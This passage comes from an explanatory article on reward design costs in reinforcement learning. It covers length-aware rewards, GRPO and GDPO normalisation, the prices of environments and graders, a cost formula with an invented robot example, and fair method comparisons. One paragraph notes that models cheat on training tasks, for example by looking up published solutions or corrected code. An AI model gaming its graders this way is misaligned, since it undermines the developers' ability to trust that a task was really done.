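The average covers the model's current attempts at the same question, and r is the level of effort requested in the prompt, from 0.2 to 1. If correct answers average 4,000 tokens and r is 0.5, the limit is 5,000 tokens. For an easier question where they average 400 tokens, the limit at the same r is 500. A wrong answer always gets a reward of 0, so its reward can equal that of a long correct answer but never exceed it.

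On maths problems, models trained this way matched their original accuracy with 1.9 to 3.7 times fewer tokens. Users can also choose the effort level after training, much as AMOR's operators could change a robot's reward weights. However, the trained models were less accurate than the original model on GPQA and MMLU, two tests of general and scientific knowledge. The comparison with fixed penalties covers only a small model and two values of λ a factor of ten apart, so a value in between might have worked. Kleinman and colleagues still had to choose the constant 2.5, but they used the same value for all questions.

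### Normalising each reward separately

The training algorithm can also blur the differences between rewards. DeepSeek used GRPO, which generates a group of responses to each question and calculates how much better or worse each one is than the rest:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that when several rewards go into one total, different totals can produce the same advantages. Suppose the model writes two responses, and each can earn 1 for correctness and 1 for format. If the first earns nothing and the second earns 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second instead earns both rewards, the advantages are the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between the totals.

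GDPO calculates the advantage for each reward separately and then adds them. The second response now gets an advantage of 0.71 if it meets one goal and 1.41 if it meets both. GDPO then rescales the totals across the whole batch so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

GRPO can also cancel out the weight on a reward. If every response in a group is correct, only the length reward differs between them, and dividing by the standard deviation removes its weight, so halving that weight has no effect for that group.

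Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens. They found that changing the weight of the length reward had little effect with either algorithm. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. They attribute this to brevity being much easier to learn than correctness, so the model learns to be brief first whatever the weights.

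Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. The table shows the results on AIME:

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length rewarded separately | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length rewarded separately | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

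With a separate length reward, both algorithms made the model less accurate than before training. Accuracy rose only in the last row. The test has 30 questions, so gaps of a few points are uncertain, but this version of GDPO also did at least as well as the same version of GRPO on the four other maths tests. Once the length reward depended on correctness, lowering its weight allowed steadily more long answers, so the weight could be used to control answer length.

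Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, a simpler fix that other developers use. On a tool-calling task, the model trained this way never learned the required format, while the model trained with GDPO followed it 81% of the time and the one trained with ordinary GRPO 76%. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) also used GDPO, to train a model that answers questions with a search engine.

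Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found a related problem within a single rubric, where some parts of the score fell while the total rose. One of their remedies is similar to GDPO and compares responses on each part of the rubric separately. With these methods, the developer must still decide how much each reward should count. HERON's ranking of human ratings avoids that choice, but only if the developer can put the goals in order.

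### The price of environments and graders

A checker takes very little compute to run, and for maths it can take little work to build. Kleinman's and Liu's teams both used a public collection of about 40,000 competition problems with known answers. Training a model to use software takes more work, because somebody has to build an environment, such as a working copy of a website, and write tasks for it, each with its own grader.

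Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build environments for the research group Epoch AI's newsletter. Several of them said a task costs $200 to $2,000, with rare and complex software tasks reaching $20,000. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, a copy of a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones.

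One environment can support hundreds of tasks, which spreads its cost. If an environment costs $300,000 and each of its 300 tasks costs another $1,000, the total is $600,000, or $2,000 per task. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training R1-Zero and R1 at $294,000, excluding the base model. For large laboratories, computing still costs far more than environments. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in one year. Projections put OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2026 at around $19 billion.

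Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues for better tasks by comparing the price of a task with the cost of the compute used to train on it. It assumes 64 attempts per task, each using 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, for a total of $480. Five training runs would cost $2,400, so a developer who saves a few hundred dollars by buying a poor task could waste more than that on compute. Mechanize sells environments and has an interest in this conclusion, and its token count was a projection. At 50,000 tokens per attempt, the five runs would cost only $240.

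Much of the work goes into stopping models from cheating, for example by searching for a published solution or finding the corrected code in a later version of the same project. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named preventing this as the most important mark of quality, even though models had become less prone to cheating over the previous year. One founder said checking a grader for loopholes takes "many many iterations". The interviews don't include a rate of cheating to compare with the one Mahmoud and colleagues measured for rubrics.

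Tasks also have to suit the model's current ability. If every attempt at a task fails or every attempt succeeds, GRPO has no differences to learn from. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%. At 2%, a group of 16 attempts has only a 28% chance of containing a success, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance. A developer might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A collection of tasks therefore needs renewal, as a reward model does, but for a different reason. A maths problem that has become too easy still has the right answer and can still help to train a weaker model. An outdated reward model may give high scores to bad responses, so its owner has to notice the fault before they can fix it.

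## Comparing total cost on a given project

Some of these methods save training runs, some save an engineer's hours, and some need labels in exchange. To compare them on one project, a team can put a price on each:

total cost = N·c·(1 + h) + H·w + L·p + V

N is the number of training runs, c is the cost of an ordinary run, and h is the training overhead, which is 0.25 for a method that makes each run 25% longer. H is the number of hours people spend on the reward, and w is their hourly wage. L is the number of labels, and p is the price per label. V is the cost of checking the final policy.

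### When a slower method is cheaper

Suppose two methods differ only in their training. One needs N₁ ordinary runs, and the other needs N₂ runs that each take 25% longer. The slower method is cheaper when:

1.25·N₂ < N₁, or N₂ < 0.8·N₁

If a method makes each training run take 25% longer, it reduces total training time only if it needs fewer than 80% as many runs. For example, it must need seven or fewer runs if the ordinary method needs ten. If a method increases the time per run by a fraction h, the threshold is 1/(1 + h), which is 91% for an overhead of 10% and 50% for a method that doubles the time per run.

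When runs are cheap, an engineer's time can matter far more than the number of runs. If a run costs $0.50 and an engineer costs $100 an hour, a method that saves one hour of work can use almost 200 extra runs and still be cheaper. If a run costs $2,000, saving one run is worth 20 hours of the engineer's time.

Teams can easily forget to budget time for checking a policy that already has a high score. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 9 of 67 policies trained on humanoid tasks earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but raters judged all nine to move unnaturally. Rare failures take longer to check for. To be 95% confident that a robot collides on fewer than 1% of its trips, a team needs 299 trips in a row without a collision, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. A fast simulator can run these trips in minutes, but real trips of ten minutes each would take about 50 hours.

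### What the published figures imply

On the traffic task, a Bayesian search for reward weights took 5 to 15 times as many tuning iterations as HERON. Each HERON run takes 25% longer, so the search used 4 to 12 times as much computing. But that overhead recurs every time the team retrains its policy. If HERON needs 10 runs and the search needs 50, HERON initially saves the equivalent of 37.5 ordinary runs, and each retraining reduces that saving by a quarter of a run. With weekly retraining, the saving would last 150 weeks, or almost three years. If an engineer has to spend a day ranking the signals for HERON, that day counts toward H.

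The gap looks much larger for constraints. The failed grid search by Roy and colleagues used 343 runs of 3 million steps, or about 1.03 billion steps, while one of their constrained runs took 10 million. But the ratio depends on what the constrained method's cost includes:

| Cost of the constrained method | Steps | Grid search compared with this |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 10 million | 103 times |
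| One run with 25% overhead | equivalent to 12.5 million | 82 times |
| Five runs with different random seeds | 50 million | 21 times |
| Three versions of the method, five runs each | 150 million | 7 times |

Roy and colleagues averaged their constrained results over five random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a run. The version that worked best was the third they had tried with all five limits. A ratio of 7 is pessimistic, because a team that uses the finished method doesn't have to repeat its development, and repeating the grid search over five seeds would also take five times as many runs.

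The grid search found no good policy even with only three requirements to meet, so nobody knows how much training it would have needed to find one. The search with two requirements gives a more conservative estimate. In that search, finding a good combination by random trial would take about 17 runs, or 50 million steps, five times as many steps as the constrained run took.

Kim and colleagues counted nine tuning passes with hand-set weights and three with constraints. With an overhead of 10%, the three constrained passes are equivalent to 3.3 ordinary ones, so hand-tuning took 2.7 times as much tuning. This comparison leaves out the time spent writing the constraints.

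Developing a method can take many more training runs than using it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes ERA-U, a system in which a language model writes rewards and a second model judges the trained policies. The researchers tried 24 configurations, mostly with 24 to 30 training runs per search. One search per configuration would take about 600 to 700 runs, and the total was higher because they used several tasks and seeds. A full search with the finished system takes 40 runs.

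### An invented project

All the figures in this example are invented. A team wants to train a delivery robot to drive quickly without collisions or sudden braking. An engineer costs $100 an hour, and each human comparison costs $0.10.

In simulation, a run costs $0.50, for 15 minutes on a graphics card at $2 an hour. Checking the final policy takes four hours of the engineer's time, or $400. Without a simulator, a run costs $2,000, because an attendant paid $50 an hour must spend a 40-hour week with one real robot. The 299 test trips take the attendant 50 hours, or $2,500.

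| Method | Runs | Overhead | Engineer's hours | Labels | Total in simulation | Total on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuning | 20 | 0% | 40 | 0 | $4,400 | $46,500 |
| Weight search | 150 | 0% | 12 | 0 | $1,700 | $303,700 |
| Constraints | 8 | 10% | 24 | 0 | $2,800 | $22,500 |
| Human comparisons | 4 | 25% | 40 | 2,000 | $4,600 | $16,700 |

For example, constraints on the real robot cost $17,600 for training (8 × $2,000 × 1.1), $2,400 for the engineer (24 × $100) and $2,500 for checking, for a total of $22,500.

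In simulation, the weight search is the cheapest method even though it needs the most runs, because computing costs almost nothing and the search saves the engineer's time. On the real robot, it is by far the most expensive method, and it would take almost three years with one robot. The search would also try some weights that barely penalise collisions, and the table doesn't include the cost of any resulting repairs.

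The search is cheaper than constraints only when a simulated run costs less than about $8.50, which buys just over four hours on the graphics card. At the same hourly rate, a 24-hour run like Kim and colleagues' would cost $48, so constraints would be the better choice.

Human comparisons are less certain to be the cheapest option on the real robot. If they took seven runs instead of four, they would cost $24,200, more than constraints, and an estimate made before the project starts could easily be wrong by three runs. No plausible error would make the weight search competitive on the real robot.

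A team with a reasonably accurate simulator could search for weights in simulation for $1,700, then spend $6,000 on three real runs to correct for the simulator's errors. With the real test trips, the total would be $10,200, less than any method costs on the real robot alone.

### Choosing a method by what the team has

A sensible first step is to train once or twice with the simplest reward that might work, because the weights may hardly matter. Those runs also show what a run costs. If the policy isn't good enough, the team can look for the rows that describe its situation:

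| What the team has | What to try | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted metric and cheap runs | A weight search, or a language model that writes rewards | The metric leaves out something people care about |
| Clear limits | Constraints | No policy can meet all the limits, or several goals have no natural limit |
| A clear ranking of signals | A reward model trained on that ranking | The order of importance changes with the situation |
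| People who can judge behaviour | Human comparisons | The video hides what matters, such as force |
| Demonstrations | A style reward or inverse reinforcement learning | The robot's body or task differs too much from the recordings |
| Many similar tasks | A ready-made reward model, or one set of constraints for all of them | The model misjudges the team's own recordings |

If several rows apply, the team can estimate the runs, hours and labels each method needs and put them into the formula. It can also combine methods, for instance by setting a limit on collisions and using human comparisons to judge how smoothly the robot drives. For language models, a program that checks answers serves as the trusted metric. If no row applies, the team can still tune by hand, preferably scoring the weights against recorded behaviour before each run.

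Setup costs matter less when they are spread over many tasks. If a method costs $6,000 extra to set up and then saves $500 per task, it breaks even after 12 tasks. A team with one robot might reasonably reject a method that would suit a company with fifty robots.

When runs are expensive, shortening them also helps. In their work on Gran Turismo, Ma and colleagues gave trial agents only a fifth of the final agent's training. From the second round on, new agents could also learn from the recorded experience of the previous round's best agent. The trial agents probably hadn't finished learning, but they were usually good enough to compare.

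*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) offers some support for short trials, though it covers training settings such as the learning rate, not reward weights. When results were averaged over several seeds, agents with good settings tended to learn quickly, and those with bad settings fell behind soon after training began. Single runs were much less predictable, so one short run is weak evidence against a reward.

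The team should also decide in advance how much to spend before changing methods. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that later rounds of automated reward writing brought smaller gains, probably because they mostly adjusted weights and seldom changed the reward's structure. More complicated methods weren't reliably better. Only four of the 30 design choices tested clearly helped, including simple ones such as summarising the feedback given to the language model.

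### Designing a fair comparison

Testing two methods is often too expensive for a single project. On the invented team's real robot, choosing constraints instead of human comparisons would waste $5,800, but testing both would add at least $16,700. Testing both makes more sense in simulation, for a team with many similar tasks, or for researchers who want others to use the result.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that no precise procedure guarantees a perfectly fair experiment, so researchers have to make choices they can justify. The most important choice is the tuning budget for each method. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that if researchers tune one method heavily and leave the other at its default settings, the result measures tuning effort as much as quality. The two methods can have different settings, but they need a comparable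 opportunity to perform well.

Eimer and colleagues recommend giving every method the same budget and reporting the range of settings searched. If the budget is in hours instead of runs, the hardware should be comparable too. Without run counts, readers could miss large differences in tuning effort. The published settings for IDAAC, an algorithm for playing video games, had taken 810 runs to tune. In Eimer and colleagues' experiments, an automated search called DEHB, with budgets of only 16 and 64 runs, found settings that ranked slightly ahead on average across three games. They also repeated each search three times to check its reliability, and a team that did the same would have to count the runs from all three.

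The final test needs new random seeds, because a method tested on its tuning seeds would have an unfair advantage over one tested on new ones. On Acrobot, a simple task in which a jointed arm has to swing itself up, the best settings Eimer and colleagues found did more than four times worse with new seeds than with those used for tuning.

Both methods should also start with the same information. In the Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, people who tuned weights by hand saw 15 of the expert's comparisons, while the reward model learned from all 148. The study therefore doesn't show which method makes better use of the same comparisons. Ratner and colleagues handled this problem well by also applying their statistical model to the single reward designed for all environments. The rewards designed separately for each environment still did better, which suggests the advantage didn't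 come from the statistical model alone.

A log of human hours should include time spent writing the metric, building the labelling software, watching videos and working on ideas that failed. Label counts are a poor substitute for hours. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) notes that comparing two trajectories requires a person to assess both, while rating a trajectory requires assessing only one. Comparisons therefore require people to assess twice as many trajectories as the same number of ratings.

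Giving each method the same amount of time avoids this problem. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts spent 21 minutes with each of two labelling tools. One showed pairs of behaviours, and the other let people compare whole groups. The group tool led to a better policy in seven of ten sessions, but if the tools were equally good, it would still do at least this well about 17% of the time.

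If the same people try both methods, they may be faster the second time because they know the task better. Ratner and colleagues noticed strong learning effects in a pilot study for their robot-arm experiment, so they varied the order between participants. In their grid-world study, everyone used their new method first, which may have put it at a slight disadvantage.

The total should include every run, even those that crashed, used a mistaken reward or produced an unusable policy. If a method succeeds in one of three attempts, the expected cost of a usable policy is about three times the cost of one attempt. Researchers should list the cost of developing a new method separately, because later users won't have to repeat that work.

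Finally, the comparison should include an environment that was not used to tune either method. Ratner and colleagues used 100 randomly generated grid worlds, and Bukharin and colleagues changed the speed limit halfway through training. A team can test each policy there unchanged, then record how many runs and hours it takes to make it work again. A reward that took longer to design may still take less work over the life of a project if it needs less retuning after each change.
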